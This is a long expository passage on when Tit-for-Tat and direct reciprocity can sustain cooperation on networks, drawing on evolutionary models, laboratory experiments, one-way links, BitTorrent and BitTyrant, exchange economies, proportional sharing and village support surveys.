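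Sun, Su and Wang (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions*, calculate how much repetition helps on a network of any shape. They describe the network by a single number τ, the benefit-to-cost ratio that cooperation would need if neighbours played only once. On a large network where everybody has k neighbours, τ is approximately k. If the game is endless and free of mistakes, and players use fixed rules that respond only to the partner's last move, as Tit-for-Tat does, the required ratio becomes

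(5τ + 1) / (τ + 5).

When each player has ten neighbours, repetition therefore cuts the required ratio from about 10 to 3.4. If players can also consider their own last move, the required ratio is (529τ + 239) / (239τ + 529), or about 1.9 in the same network. As τ grows, the two ratios approach 5 and 2.2 but never exceed them, so repetition can sustain cooperation even on networks very unfavourable to it in a single encounter.

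These thresholds apply to populations that can adopt any rule in the class, not to Tit-for-Tat alone, and they mark the point at which cooperation makes up more than half of all moves. For fixed rules based only on the partner's last move, any error rate above zero removes the benefit of repetition, and the requirement returns to τ. In long, error-free games, Sun and colleagues find that longer memories support more cooperation, but Tit-for-Tat cannot benefit because its memory is limited to one move.

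Cooperation does not always need a network to evolve. Earlier studies of well-mixed populations found that b/c must exceed 2 for much cooperation to evolve among players who remember one round. Tkadlec and colleagues showed that a ratio only slightly above 1 can be enough at intermediate mutation rates. Nowak extended this work to much larger populations. Payoffs stayed low in many prisoner's dilemmas with 100 individuals, but a population of 1,000 with a mutation rate of 1 per cent reached the maximum payoff in every prisoner's dilemma tested. In donation games, high levels of cooperation evolved even when c was 99.7 per cent of b.

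The length of each phase of the cycle explains this. A population of defectors persists until mutation produces enough players similar to Tit-for-Tat to invade together, so more mutation shortens the wait. A cooperative population usually collapses because its reciprocators become too lenient. In a large population, a steady supply of mutants maintains a mixture of strategies, which slows the drift toward leniency. Tit-for-Tat mainly gets cooperation started, and more forgiving strategies then tend to keep it going. These simulations mostly use endless games with very few mistakes, and their results don't hold if mutation is so frequent that it overwhelms selection.

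### Experiments with pairs

Laboratory experiments can set δ directly. After each round, a computer randomly determines whether the pair will play another, and the participants know the odds. When Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan introduced this method in 1978, raising δ from 0.105 to 0.895 increased first-round cooperation only modestly, from 19 to 36 per cent. But each participant played only one repeated game per condition, against a programmed opponent.

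In later experiments, people played many repeated games in succession. Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, compared games of uncertain length with games of fixed length and found that the prospect of future rounds considerably reduced opportunism. People cooperated four times as often when the probability of another round was δ = 0.75 as in single-round games.

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled the raw data from 15 papers of this newer kind, with 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. They used the data to estimate how people would have played Roth and Murnighan's game after gaining some experience. After rescaling, its payoffs match those of the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, for which Tit-for-Tat needs a δ of at least 1/3. The estimated percentages of people who cooperate in the first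 round are:

| | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First repeated game | 49 | 55 | 62 |
| Seventh | 30 | 49 | 69 |
| Fifteenth | 20 | 50 | 81 |

Beginners hardly respond to δ. As players gain experience, they cooperate less where no threat can sustain cooperation and more where the future matters a great deal. These figures come from a fitted statistical model, which smooths over any sudden change at the threshold, but there is also direct evidence for the pattern. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's earlier experiment, *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, cooperation declined to low levels in every condition where it could not be an equilibrium.

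At δ = 0.5, cooperation can be an equilibrium in this game, but only about half of experienced players are estimated to start by cooperating. Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude from the pooled data that cooperation becomes common only when it appeals even to players who are quite unsure what their partner will do.

Suppose a player must choose between Tit-for-Tat and permanent defection, and believes that the partner follows Tit-for-Tat with probability p and otherwise always defects. Tit-for-Tat earns p(b − c)/(1 − δ) − (1 − p)c on average, and permanent defection earns pb. Tit-for-Tat is at least as good when

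p ≥ c(1 − δ) / [δ(b − c)].

With b = 3 and c = 1, the player needs to be at least 50 per cent confident in the partner at δ = 0.5, but only about 6 per cent confident at δ = 0.895. At δ = 0.105, even certainty is not enough. The formula explains why cooperation can be common at 0.895 and patchy at 0.5 even though both values satisfy the equilibrium condition.

### Experiments on fixed networks

For years, experiments found that placing participants on a fixed network produced no more cooperation than mixing them at random. Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, suspected that the earlier studies had used the wrong payoffs. Evolutionary theory predicts that if people imitate neighbours who do well, cooperation will survive on a network when the benefit-to-cost ratio, b/c, exceeds the number of neighbours, k. Most of the earlier experiments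 had not met this condition. One used a ratio of 3 and gave each participant four neighbours.

Rand and colleagues arranged participants in a ring and linked each to the nearest k people. In every round, a participant either did nothing or paid 10 units per neighbour to give each of them a benefit. Everyone then saw what their neighbours had done and earned. In a first experiment, 109 Yale students played 50 rounds with b/c = 6 and k = 2. Cooperation stayed high among those who kept their places in the ring but declined among those whose positions changed at random every round.

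A second experiment recruited 1,163 people online and tested all nine combinations of b/c and k at values of 2, 4 and 6. Each session lasted 15 rounds, though participants did not know the number. In the second half of the session, cooperation held steady where b/c exceeded k and kept falling elsewhere. It also fell when b/c exceeded k but the researchers reshuffled the network every round. On the fixed networks with b/c above k, cooperators formed clusters and shared the benefits among themselves. Defectors on these networks did not earn significantly more than cooperators, although they did when b/c was at or below k.

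This is good evidence that fixed links can support cooperation, but it is not a test of Tit-for-Tat between pairs. Participants had to treat all their neighbours alike, so anyone who stopped helping a defector also had to stop helping their other neighbours. That breaks the assumption that retaliation affects only the defector. It may help explain why the required ratio rises with the number of neighbours here but not on independent links.

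People can target defectors if they can change their links. In Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, participants who could frequently change their links tended to drop defectors and form new links with cooperators, and cooperation stayed high. When they could change links only occasionally, cooperation failed. Cutting a link resembles Tit-for-Tat's refusal to help because it deprives the defector of a partner without harming the punisher's other partners.

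### A stake in every pairing

In all these settings, each member of a pair gains when the other cooperates, even if one of them is hostile, random or badly programmed. Axelrod used the same payoffs for every match, so any two programs could each gain 2 points a round by moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. The network models use the same b and c for everybody, as does each condition of Rand and colleagues' 2014 experiment. The pairs in the repeated-game experiments also faced symmetric payoffs.

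Each player's payoff is also the sum or average of its payoffs from all its partners, and the two give the same incentives when everyone has a fixed set of partners. A tournament program that lost one opponent's cooperation lost 2 points a round in that match, however well it did in its other matches. On the ring, a sixth cooperating neighbour was worth as much as the first.

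## Links where only one side benefits

In those tournaments and experiments, the players in every pair could benefit each other, but many neighbours on a network cannot. In the earlier example, sensor i has a crude instrument and its neighbour j has a precise one. A unit of information from j is worth vᵢ to i, a unit from i is worth vⱼ to j, and giving a unit costs either of them c. In the donation game, vᵢ and vⱼ both equal b, but here vᵢ is large and vⱼ is small, possibly zero.

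### The less interested side decides

Suppose both agents follow Tit-for-Tat and give each other one unit a round. By the usual threshold, i has reason to continue if δ ≥ c/vᵢ, and j if δ ≥ c/vⱼ. Both must continue for the exchange to last, so the smaller of the two values sets the requirement. If vᵢ = 4, vⱼ = 1.2 and c = 1, then i would cooperate when δ is at least 0.25, but j only when δ is at least about 0.83. At δ = 0.5 the exchange breaks down, and it would even if vᵢ were 40, because i's benefit doesn't affect j's decision.

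If vⱼ is no larger than c, equal exchange fails at every δ below 1, because agent j would give up c in each round to get back at most c a round later. If vⱼ is zero, j gives up c with each gift and gets nothing of value back, so it does best by never giving, whatever the value of δ. Agent i can stop giving in response, but j loses nothing when i stops.

Xu and colleagues state the point as a general rule. Where agents lack "bilateral interests", they write, "direct reciprocity algorithms cannot be applied". They assert this in several places without proving it, and their formal comparison with Tit-for-Tat begins by assuming that interests are bilateral. The comparison nevertheless contains the reason. In it, j keeps giving i an amount aⱼᵢ only if

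δ × (j's benefit with i's contribution − j's benefit without it) ≥ aⱼᵢ.

If i's contribution adds nothing, the left side of the condition is zero for every δ, so only a gift of zero satisfies it. The rule is correct for such links, but it is too strong for links where j has some interest, though less than i, because the two amounts in the condition need not be equal.

### Trading at an unequal rate

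If j cares less about the exchange, i can offer more. Let i give r units for every unit it receives, with each agent stopping if the other failed to deliver its agreed amount in the previous round. Agent i then pays rc to receive vᵢ a round later, and accepts any rate up to δvᵢ/c. Agent j pays c to receive rvⱼ, and accepts any rate from c/(δvⱼ) upwards. Some rate suits both if the lower limit does not exceed the upper one, that is, if δ²vᵢvⱼ ≥ c², or

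δ ≥ c / √(vᵢvⱼ).

With vᵢ = 4, vⱼ = 1.2 and c = 1, the threshold falls from 0.83 to 0.46. More patience widens the range of workable rates:

| δ | Fewest units j will accept for each unit it gives | Most units i will give for each unit it receives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.08 | 1.60 (no deal) |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 2.00 |
| 0.6 | 1.39 | 2.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 3.60 |

Equal exchange, at a rate of 1, falls inside the range only in the last row.

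An unequal exchange rate can sustain trade even on a link where vⱼ is below c. If vⱼ is 0.5, j loses from equal exchange because each unit it receives is worth 0.5 and each unit it gives costs 1. But i values j's information enough to give more than it receives and still benefit, so the pair can trade once δ reaches 0.71. If vⱼ is at or below c²/vᵢ, which is 0.25 in this example, no δ under 1 is enough. A link can therefore be effectively one-way even though both agents would like to receive information.

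Unequal rates reduce a pair's total gain when the amount agents can give is limited. In Xu and colleagues' model, no agent can share more than one unit with a neighbour in a period. Agent i cannot offer 1.39 units, so j gives only 0.72 of a unit in return for i's one, which is the most j will give at δ = 0.6. The unequal rate sustains the exchange, but the pair gains 2.36 a round, about a quarter less than the 3.2 they would gain if both gave a full unit.

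Someone also has to find the exchange rate. A program that copies the amount it last received will always settle on equal exchange. Xu and colleagues' version of Tit-for-Tat avoids this by fixing an amount for each direction of each link in advance, but they note that computing the best set of amounts for a whole network is often intractable. Bargaining is also a problem, because if i cannot observe vⱼ, j has a reason to play down its interest. At δ = 0.6, j could demand 2.4 units for each unit it gives and still get them.

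### Internet traffic that flows one way

In a companion paper, *Designing Rating Systems to Promote Mutual Security for Interconnected Networks*, Xu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2012) apply the same reasoning to internet security. The internet joins many separately run networks, called autonomous systems, and each can pass malicious software to others in the traffic it sends. The researchers study how to get these networks to filter their outgoing traffic. Filtering at the source works better than filtering on arrival because a network has more control over its own machines, but the sender bears the cost and the receiver gets the benefit.

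In most of the simulations, a unit of traffic has a 30 per cent chance of carrying malware if the sender doesn't filter it and a 5 per cent chance if it does. Cleaning up an infected unit costs the receiver 1. An outgoing filter costs its owner 0.3 per unit of time and saves the receiver 0.25 per unit of traffic on average. If two networks deal only with each other and each sends 2 units of traffic per period, where a period is one unit of time, each saves 0.5 per period from the other's filter. Tit-for-Tat can then support filtering if δ is at least 0.6.

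Suppose the first network sends traffic to the second but receives none. The second would benefit if the first filtered, but it sends the first no traffic that it could leave unfiltered in retaliation. As Xu and colleagues note, Tit-for-Tat does not work here. It may also fail when traffic flows both ways. A network that receives less than 1.2 units per period from its partner saves less than 0.3 from the partner's filter, which is less than its own filter costs.

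An unequal rate is harder to arrange in this setting. In the model, a filter costs a network the same however thoroughly it filters, so the less interested network cannot halve its cost by offering half the protection. To spend less, it would have to skip filtering in some periods.

The network with the least to gain can also make things worse for the whole group. Xu and colleagues propose a rating system in which an agency recommends that networks filter, lowers the rating of any that appear not to, and tells the rest to filter less carefully for low-rated networks. The agency's monitoring is imperfect, so it sometimes punishes networks that did filter. Because the punishment must be harsh enough to get the network with the least incoming traffic to filter, these mistakes are harsher for all the others too.

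Excusing the least interested members from filtering sometimes lowers total security costs. In one example with six networks, two receive 2 and 5 units of traffic, while the other four receive between 15 and 25. Total security costs are 7.58 if the agency asks all six to filter and 6.74 if it excuses those two. The internet often has a similar structure, with a densely connected core and small networks attached at the edge. In Xu and colleagues' simulation of that structure, excusing the edge networks lowers total costs once the group has more than 22 members.

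### Needs that are mutual but rare

Two neighbours may both value each other's help but seldom need it. Suppose that in each round each of them needs a favour with probability p. A favour is worth b to the one who receives it and costs c to the one who does it, and a refusal ends the relationship. Someone who grants a request pays c now and keeps a relationship worth p(b − c) in each later round. Granting it pays if

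δp(b − c) / (1 − δ) ≥ c, or δ ≥ c / [c + p(b − c)].

When p = 1, the threshold is the standard c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, it rises from 0.33 to 0.83 if each neighbour needs help one round in ten, and to 0.98 if they need it one round in a hundred. The threshold is the same under a gentler rule, in which each neighbour refuses only as long as the other's most recent answer was a refusal.

Rearranging the condition shows what matters:

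δp / (1 − δ) ≥ c / (b − c).

The left side is the number of favours a neighbour can still expect to need, with later ones counting for less. In the example, this number must be at least one half, whether the favours come weekly or once in ten years. Rare needs are a problem because most relationships end before the next need arises.

One neighbour may need help more often than the other. If i asks for help with probability pᵢ and j with probability pⱼ, then j gains pⱼb − pᵢc per round on average from the relationship. This is positive only if j needs help more than c/b times as often as i does. With b = 3 and c = 1, someone who needs help less than a third as often as their neighbour has no selfish reason to keep helping, even if δ is very close to 1.

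Jackson, Rodríguez and Tan (2012), in *Social Capital and Social Quilts*, assume that any two people in a community deal with each other too rarely to sustain an exchange of favours. They argue that the prospect of losing several relationships at once can sustain it. Gallo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperation and Cognition in Social Networks*, tested a simplified version of this model in the laboratory. They set the cost of a favour above the value of one relationship but below the value of two, so no participant had a selfish reason to do a favour just to keep one relationship.

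In each turn, the computer picked a participant, who either did a favour or deleted one of their links. Participants deleted fewer links in networks where a refusal would set off further losses, so that they would eventually lose at least two links. But they had to learn to do this. In the first phase, the shape of the network made no significant difference, and the participants' general attitude to sharing with others mattered most. The shape mattered only in the second phase, after they had practised against computer players.

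Rare contact also leaves partners with little information about each other. *Robust Incentive Techniques for Peer-to-Peer Networks* (Feldman, Lai and colleagues, 2004) simulates file sharing in which each user asks a randomly chosen user for a file every round. Receiving a file adds 7 to the requester's score and providing it takes 1 from the provider's, so full cooperation earns everyone an average of 6 per round. Some users always share, some never do, and the rest are more willing to help those who have given a lot relative to what they have taken. These reciprocators can judge others only by their own past dealings with them. Users tend to switch to strategies that score better.

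With 60 users, the average score settled at 3.7, and with 120 it fell to 0.5. By the formula above, the thresholds for δ are 0.91 and 0.95. Users in the simulation had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaving in any round, so they easily met both. The problem was that users didn't know what others had done for anyone else. In the smaller population no defectors survived, but a cooperative user might still ask the same person for help twice before being asked for anything in return, and that person could refuse. In the larger population, repeat meetings were even rarer, and users' records held too little information to support cooperation.

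More frequent contact, bigger favours or longer relationships can sustain cooperation on a link of this kind by raising the value of future exchanges, but none of them helps if vⱼ is zero. Feldman and colleagues mention a case in which A wants something from B, B from C, and C from A, so all three could gain even though no two of them have anything to exchange.

### Other favours, payments and status

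Perhaps links between people are rarely one-way. A colleague who has nothing to learn from you may still want your help with a grant application, your money or your good opinion. If so, setting vⱼ to zero leaves out these benefits.

The arithmetic supports part of this objection. Suppose j has information that i wants, and i has computing time that j wants. Each favour costs the giver 1 and is worth 3 to the receiver. Taken separately, these are two one-way links, and Tit-for-Tat fails on both. If each agent makes its favour depend on the other's, the two links form an ordinary donation game with a threshold of 1/3.

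A mutual exchange can also sustain a one-way favour between the same two players. Suppose i and j already exchange favours with b = 3 and c = 1, and i asks j for an extra one-way favour at a further cost of 1. If i will withdraw its help unless j does both, j gives up 2 to receive 3 each round, and has reason to agree when δ is at least 2/3.

Biologists and economists have recently studied such linkage as multichannel games. Donahue, Hauser and colleagues (2020), in *Evolving cooperation in multichannel games*, point out that teams work on several projects at once and that nations deal with each other on trade, climate and security. The usual theory treats each repeated game in isolation, so it misses attempts to use a partner's stake in one game to enforce cooperation in another. *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games* likewise observes that most theory and experiments assume the games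 are independent, largely because this assumption keeps the number of possible strategies small. Basak and Sengupta (2024), in *Evolution of cooperation in multichannel games on multiplex networks*, add that a person may have different partners in different areas of life. This matters here because i can use a second relationship as leverage over j only if that relationship is also with j.

People in a village or an office often have other dealings through which the side that gains nothing can be repaid. Programs that exchange a single kind of file or measurement usually do not, and a rule that keeps a separate record for each service would miss such repayment even if it occurred. Internet networks are an intermediate case. A network that receives dangerous traffic could refuse further traffic from the sender, which presumably benefits when its traffic arrives. Xu and colleagues mention denying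 or limiting service as possible responses, but their model includes only the choice about filtering. Refusal would also hurt the network that refuses, because it would lose useful communication along with the malware.

Payment can sustain cooperation even when agent i has no favour to offer agent j in return. Suppose i pays j an amount m for each unit, and each stops if the other failed to deliver or pay in the previous round. Agent j keeps supplying if δm ≥ c, and i keeps paying if δvᵢ ≥ m. A price that satisfies both conditions exists when δ ≥ √(c/vᵢ), which is 0.5 for vᵢ = 4 and c = 1. If an outside party enforces the payment, the agents need no patience.

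In their survey of file-sharing systems, *Overcoming Free-Riding Behavior in Peer-to-Peer Systems*, Feldman and Chuang (2005) judged payment schemes flexible but apparently very impractical, because they need a system for keeping accounts and making tiny payments. In one design they describe, senders attach tokens to their data, and the machines that relay the data later redeem the tokens at a trusted accounting centre. In another, which needs no centre, each machine buys the data from the previous one and sells it on at a higher price. In either design, the buyer may not know what the service costs the provider or be able to check that the provider performed it.

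Some people get pleasure from giving, which economists call a warm glow. If giving a unit brings j a pleasure worth w, its net cost falls from c to c − w. On a one-way link, j gives only if w is greater than c, whatever i does, so Tit-for-Tat has no effect. If w is less than c, each gift leaves j worse off, and i has nothing to withhold in response. Feldman and Chuang describe a model in which the cost of contributing rises as fewer users contribute, so a system collapses if its users are not generous enough overall. Measurements they cite suggest that generosity was limited on the file-sharing network Gnutella, where about 70 per cent of users provided no files in 2000 and 85 per cent free-rode in 2005.

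If j values i's own respect or gratitude, and i would withdraw it after a refusal, then vⱼ should include that status benefit. Even a small benefit can be enough. With vᵢ = 4, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, the pair can find a workable rate once vⱼ exceeds about 0.31, provided that i can give more than three units for each one it gets. But if j's reputation depends on what everyone else thinks, i cannot take it away alone. Agent j then has a reason to give only if other people hear of a refusal and care about it, so the incentive is one of indirect reciprocity.

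## How common mutual interest is: file sharing and village networks

Tit-for-Tat works only between pairs in which each member wants what the other can give, so its value to a network depends on how common such pairs are. Researchers have looked for them in file-sharing systems, where software records who has which file, and in villages, where people can say who helps them.

### BitTorrent's rule

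A website that offers a popular file normally has to upload every copy itself. BitTorrent shifts much of that work to the people downloading the file, who send parts of it to one another. Cohen (2003), who designed the system, explains in *Incentives Build Robustness in BitTorrent* that it uses a variant of Tit-for-Tat to choose who receives data. By default, a user's program uploads to four others at a time. Every ten seconds it selects those who have sent it data fastest, on average, over about the last 20 seconds. It reserves one of the four places for a user picked without regard to speed, and changes that user every 30 seconds.

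Cohen compares this free place to Tit-for-Tat's opening cooperation. The free place lets a newcomer start an exchange and helps the program find better partners. BitTorrent's memory is also nearly as short as Tit-for-Tat's. Earlier versions of the rule used long-run totals of data given and received, but they performed poorly because users come and go and the value of bandwidth changes quickly.

The main difference is that a BitTorrent user's reward also depends on what other people offer. Alice must outbid her rivals for one of Bob's upload slots. *BitTorrent is an Auction* (Levin, LaCurts and colleagues, 2008) therefore models the system as an auction in which users bid with upload speed and every winner gets an equal share of the seller's capacity.

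Suppose Bob can upload 120 kilobytes a second, so that each of his four places provides 30, and that Alice must beat an offer of 12 to win one. If she sends him 11, she gets nothing unless she happens to receive the free place. Whether she sends 13 or 50, she gets 30. Alice therefore does best by sending Bob just over 12 and using the rest of her capacity to upload to other people, whereas a patient player facing Tit-for-Tat does best by cooperating fully in every round.

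### How BitTyrant exploited it

In *Do incentives build robustness in BitTorrent?*, Piatek, Isdal and colleagues (2007) built a program called BitTyrant that plays this way. They first observed 301,595 internet addresses using BitTorrent over 48 hours in April 2006 and estimated their upload speeds. In a model based on these measurements, a user who sent each partner about 14 kilobytes a second was almost certain to get something back. Cutting the rate per partner from 100 kilobytes a second to 15 reduced the chance of a return by only 1 per cent, but a further cut to 10 reduced it by roughly 40 per cent.

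For each possible partner, BitTyrant estimates the upload speed needed for the partner to reciprocate and the download speed the partner then provides. It ranks partners by the ratio of download speed to upload speed and serves them in that order until its upload capacity runs out. It offers a partner 10 per cent less after the partner reciprocates for three rounds, and 20 per cent more if the partner fails to reciprocate.

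Piatek and colleagues ran BitTyrant alongside an ordinary program in 114 real groups of downloaders and limited both to the same upload speed. BitTyrant's median download was 1.72 times as fast, and a quarter of its downloads were at least twice as fast.

Piatek and colleagues then tested what happens when everybody uses BitTyrant, on 350 computers with upload speeds modeled on those of real users. Downloads became faster overall as long as fast users still gave away capacity they had no selfish use for. When fast users withheld that capacity, the average download time for a slow user rose from 314 to 733 seconds. They concluded that BitTorrent's rule discourages people from taking without giving, but that most of the system's speed came from a small minority of fast users who gave more than their own interest required.

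### Why pieces create mutual interest

BitTorrent also cuts each file into pieces, typically of a quarter of a megabyte. If users could exchange only whole files, two people who wanted the same film would have nothing to trade, because once one of them had it, that person would want nothing from the other. With pieces, each can hold parts of the film that the other lacks.

Two users who hold the same number of pieces are interested in each other unless their pieces are identical. If a file has only ten pieces and each user holds a random five, the chance of identical sets is 1 in 252. Mutual interest is likely even between users at very different stages of the download. A 400-megabyte file has 1,600 pieces. If Alice has a random 1 per cent of them and Bob has a random 90 per cent, the chance that Bob already holds all 16 of Alice's pieces is about 0.9¹⁶, or 18 per cent. They can trade in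 the other 82 per cent of cases.

BitTorrent improves these odds by having users download the rarest pieces first, so that they have something most neighbours still want. The program picks a user's first piece at random, however, because rare pieces tend to arrive slowly and a newcomer needs something to trade as soon as possible.

Mutual interest is valuable enough that users can gain by manipulating it. Levin and colleagues wrote a program that hides most of its pieces and reveals one to a neighbour only when that neighbour has lost interest. It picks the most common piece the neighbour lacks, so that the neighbour gains little to trade with others. In a test run, a latecomer using this program kept its neighbours interested for longer and finished sooner than one using the standard program. When all users hid their pieces, download times rose by 12 per cent on average.

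Once a user has the whole file, their links become one-way, because they can still supply everyone but need nothing from them. Cohen notes that people often stop uploading as soon as their download finishes, though it is considered polite to stay for a while. Some uploading continues only because the program runs until the user closes its window.

A user who has finished downloading one file may well want another, but BitTorrent users trade only with people downloading the same file. Trading across files would bring back the problem that splitting files into pieces solved, because the person who has the album Alice wants next may not want her film, even though someone else does.

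### The double coincidence of wants

Barter requires each side to have something the other wants, a condition economists call a double coincidence of wants. The nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons wrote that it "will rarely happen". Aperjis, Johari and Freedman (2011), in *Bilateral and Multilateral Exchanges for Peer-Assisted Content Distribution*, worked out what is lost when file sharing depends on this condition.

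They compare two systems. Under bilateral exchange, a user can download from someone only by uploading to that same person, at some exchange ratio between the two speeds. Under multilateral exchange, users earn a virtual currency by uploading to anyone and can spend it on downloads from anyone. Either system is in equilibrium when all users have chosen the amounts that are best for them at the current ratios or prices, and those choices are mutually consistent. The outcome is efficient if nobody could gain without someone else losing.

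A multilateral equilibrium is always efficient, but a bilateral one may not be. In one example, users form a ring and each wants files from both neighbours. To each user, a unit of data from the next user is worth 4 and a unit from the previous user is worth 1. Each user therefore wants the next user's data more than the next user wants theirs, and at these values gives the next user two units for every one received. A user who uploads three units sends two to the next user and gets one back, and sends one to the previous user and gets two back. The data they receive is worth 4 + 2 = 6.

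With a currency, everyone can send all three units to the previous user and receive three from the next, which are worth 12. The amount of uploading is the same, but each unit now brings back 4 instead of 2. (The 2 is the square root of 4 × 1, the same average of the two sides' values that set the threshold for trading at unequal rates.)

Aperjis and colleagues prove that, when no user has reached their upload limit, a bilateral equilibrium is efficient if and only if some set of prices would also make it a multilateral equilibrium. For every ring of trading partners, they compare the product of the upload speeds in one direction with the product in the other. If the two products differ, everyone on the ring can gain by sending suitable extra amounts in the direction with the smaller product. In the example, each user sends two units forwards and one backwards, so extra backward flow helps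 everybody. If the products match on every ring, each user can have a single price that explains all of their exchange ratios, and a currency would bring no further gain.

### How many users can trade in pairs

Because the theorem doesn't measure the loss, Aperjis and colleagues also counted the users who cannot trade at all. A user can trade in pairs if they and another user each have something the other wants. A user can trade multilaterally if they belong to a ring of any length in which each person has something the next one wants.

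In file sharing, how common mutual interest is depends on how concentrated demand is. Aperjis and colleagues assume that the popularity of the k-th most popular file is proportional to 1/kˢ, where a larger s means that a few files account for more of the demand. If s is above 1, almost everyone in a very large system can trade in pairs, however many files there are, because most users have a popular file and want another popular file. If s is below 1, pairwise trade can exclude many users who could trade in rings of three or more.

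In the extreme case, all files are equally popular. Suppose there are 7,323 files, and each user has one and wants one. The chance that a given stranger has the file a user wants and wants the file that user has is 1 in 7,323², or about 1 in 54 million. In a system of 679,523 users, only about 1.3 per cent would have a partner for a direct swap. With rings, almost everyone can trade once the number of users is somewhat above 7,323 × ln 7,323, or about 65,000. This follows from a standard result on random networks that the paper's proof relies on.

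Those numbers of files and users come from a real BitTorrent dataset with 1,364,734 downloads, in which some files were much more popular than others. Aperjis and colleagues measured each file's popularity by its downloads, then simulated users who drew their files at random according to popularity. When each user had one file and wanted another, a large majority could not trade in pairs, but nearly all could trade through rings. Rings of three were enough for most users once the system had at least 600,000 users.

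Mutual interest is much more common when users hold more files. If everyone has ten files instead of one, a stranger is ten times as likely to want one of yours and ten times as likely to have the one you want, so a match is about a hundred times as likely. In the simulations, a system whose users had five files each needed 1,000,000 members before 90 per cent could trade in pairs, while one whose users had 20 files each needed 50,000. At the size of the real dataset, over 96 per cent could trade in pairs if each user had at least ten files.

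Actual users had far fewer files, just over two on average. Only 32 per cent had more than one and 2 per cent had more than ten, although a few had over 400. When Aperjis and colleagues simulated this uneven distribution, more users were unable to trade in pairs than if everyone had held exactly two files. A large collection makes its owner easy to match but does little to help the many users with only one file find a partner.

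Even these holdings may be too high, because the researchers assumed that users kept everything they downloaded. But the simulations may understate how often real users match, because they drew each user's files and wants independently, and people with similar tastes probably own more of what each other want. The 96 per cent figure is therefore an estimate of what pairwise trade could achieve if people shared more. Most users in the data had about as little to offer as those in the one-file simulations.

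### Trade through one intermediary

A full currency requires record-keeping that everyone trusts. *One Hop Reputations for Peer to Peer File Sharing Workloads* (Piatek, Isdal and colleagues, 2008) proposed a smaller step: passing information about who has contributed through at most one intermediary. Suppose Alice wants a file from Bob, who wants nothing of hers. If she has helped Carol, and Bob has dealt with Carol, he can give Alice credit for that help. In simulations based on recorded use and in a trial on a worldwide research network, this approach gave better performance and incentives than BitTorrent.

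This is a modest form of indirect reciprocity, and it relies on second-hand information that may not be trustworthy. Feldman and Chuang point out that users can collude to give one another false praise or make false accusations against others, and that the problem gets worse when one person can easily create many identities.

### Proportional sharing

Another proposal, proportional sharing, keeps exchange between pairs but replaces BitTorrent's auction. Each agent divides what it has among its neighbours in proportion to what each gave it in the previous round. If an agent with ten units to give received six from one neighbour and two from another, it gives them 7.5 and 2.5. A neighbour that gives more gets more, so BitTyrant's strategy of offering the bare minimum no longer works. A program that Levin and colleagues built on this rule downloaded faster than the standard program when exchanging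 data with BitTorrent and BitTyrant users.

Wu and Zhang (2007), in *Proportional response dynamics leads to market equilibrium*, proved that the amounts exchanged converge to a market equilibrium, even though no money changes hands and agents use only their own records. For example, suppose three agents are connected in a row, each with one unit to give. The two at the ends can trade only with the middle agent, so they give it everything, and it splits its unit equally between them. The middle agent receives 2 units and the others receive ½ each, as if its data had twice the price of theirs.

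This is compatible with the finding that trade in pairs can be inefficient, because the two models differ in what the agents want. *Limiting the Deviation Incentives in Resource Sharing Networks* (Cheng, Deng and Li, 2020) uses a version of the model in which an agent values a unit equally whichever neighbour it comes from, so every link has mutual interest from the start. In the ring of users, a unit was worth 4 to one neighbour and 1 to the other. Proportional sharing improves trade between agents who want each other's resources, but it gives an agent no reason to serve a neighbour that has nothing it wants.

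The rule also resists several kinds of cheating. *Truthfulness of a Network Resource-Sharing Protocol* proves that agents cannot gain by misreporting how much they have or by cutting links. An agent can gain by posing as several agents, but Cheng and colleagues prove that this can at most triple what it receives.

These guarantees depend on agents following the rule closely. In *Towards Strengthening Decentralised Exchange*, Hellinga, Iosifidis and Yorke-Smith (2026) simulated 20 agents who could all trade with one another and measured how far they were from equilibrium after 400 rounds. In some runs the agents mixed proportional sharing with a greedy rule of serving only the neighbour that reciprocated best.

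| Agents' behaviour | Distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Proportional sharing | 0.002 |
| Greedy rule | 0.011 |
| Mixture of the two | 0.009 |
| Mixture, acting at different times | 0.013 |
| Mixture, with fading memory | 0.111 |
| Mixture, with both complications | 0.143 |

Fading memory did by far the most damage. Acting at different times mostly slowed the approach to equilibrium.

Hellinga and colleagues also tested lying in networks of eight agents. One agent falsely reported that it had received nothing in return for what it had given. In two networks, this agent received 7.33 and 3.92 times the value it gave, which in each case equalled everything the other seven produced. The proof of truthfulness does not cover this kind of lie. Agents also gained more by posing as several agents under the greedy and mixed rules than they can under pure proportional sharing in a network where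 everyone is connected.

### Mutual support in villages

Villagers exchange many kinds of help, so a villager who lends a neighbour money but doesn't borrow from them may receive their labour instead. *A cross-cultural dataset on the structure of social networks* (Power, Redhead and colleagues, 2026) presents data from 50 rural communities in 29 countries, collected for the ENDOW project. A typical community has about 60 households. Residents answered ten questions about support, including whom they would ask for a loan of a week's wages in an emergency and whom the men or women of the household spent their free time with. They could name as many people as they liked, and usually named two or three for each question.

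Reciprocity in such data is the share of ties that run both ways, meaning each household names the other. For the questions about company and conversation, median reciprocity across the communities was 0.32 among women and 0.22 among men. An earlier study of Dutch school friendships described reciprocity of about 0.60 as usual.

Reciprocity was much higher when the researchers combined six questions about borrowing money, borrowing household goods, help with work and company. Households often returned support in a different form from the one they received. Multichannel games model this kind of linkage.

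Part of the increase may arise simply because six questions give a household more chances to name another one back. Someone forgotten under one question may come up under the next.

Forgetting and selective naming seem to matter a great deal in these surveys. Only about a third of the free-time ties between women were reported by both women, even though time spent together is shared. This suggests that many respondents left out people who named them. The questions about loans provide a more direct check, because respondents reported both borrowing and lending. On average, only 13 per cent of reports that one household would borrow money from another were matched by the second household's report that it would lend. For household goods, the figure was 21 per cent. Power and colleagues suggest that some of the names given, especially those of borrowers, reflect aspirations more than actual exchanges.

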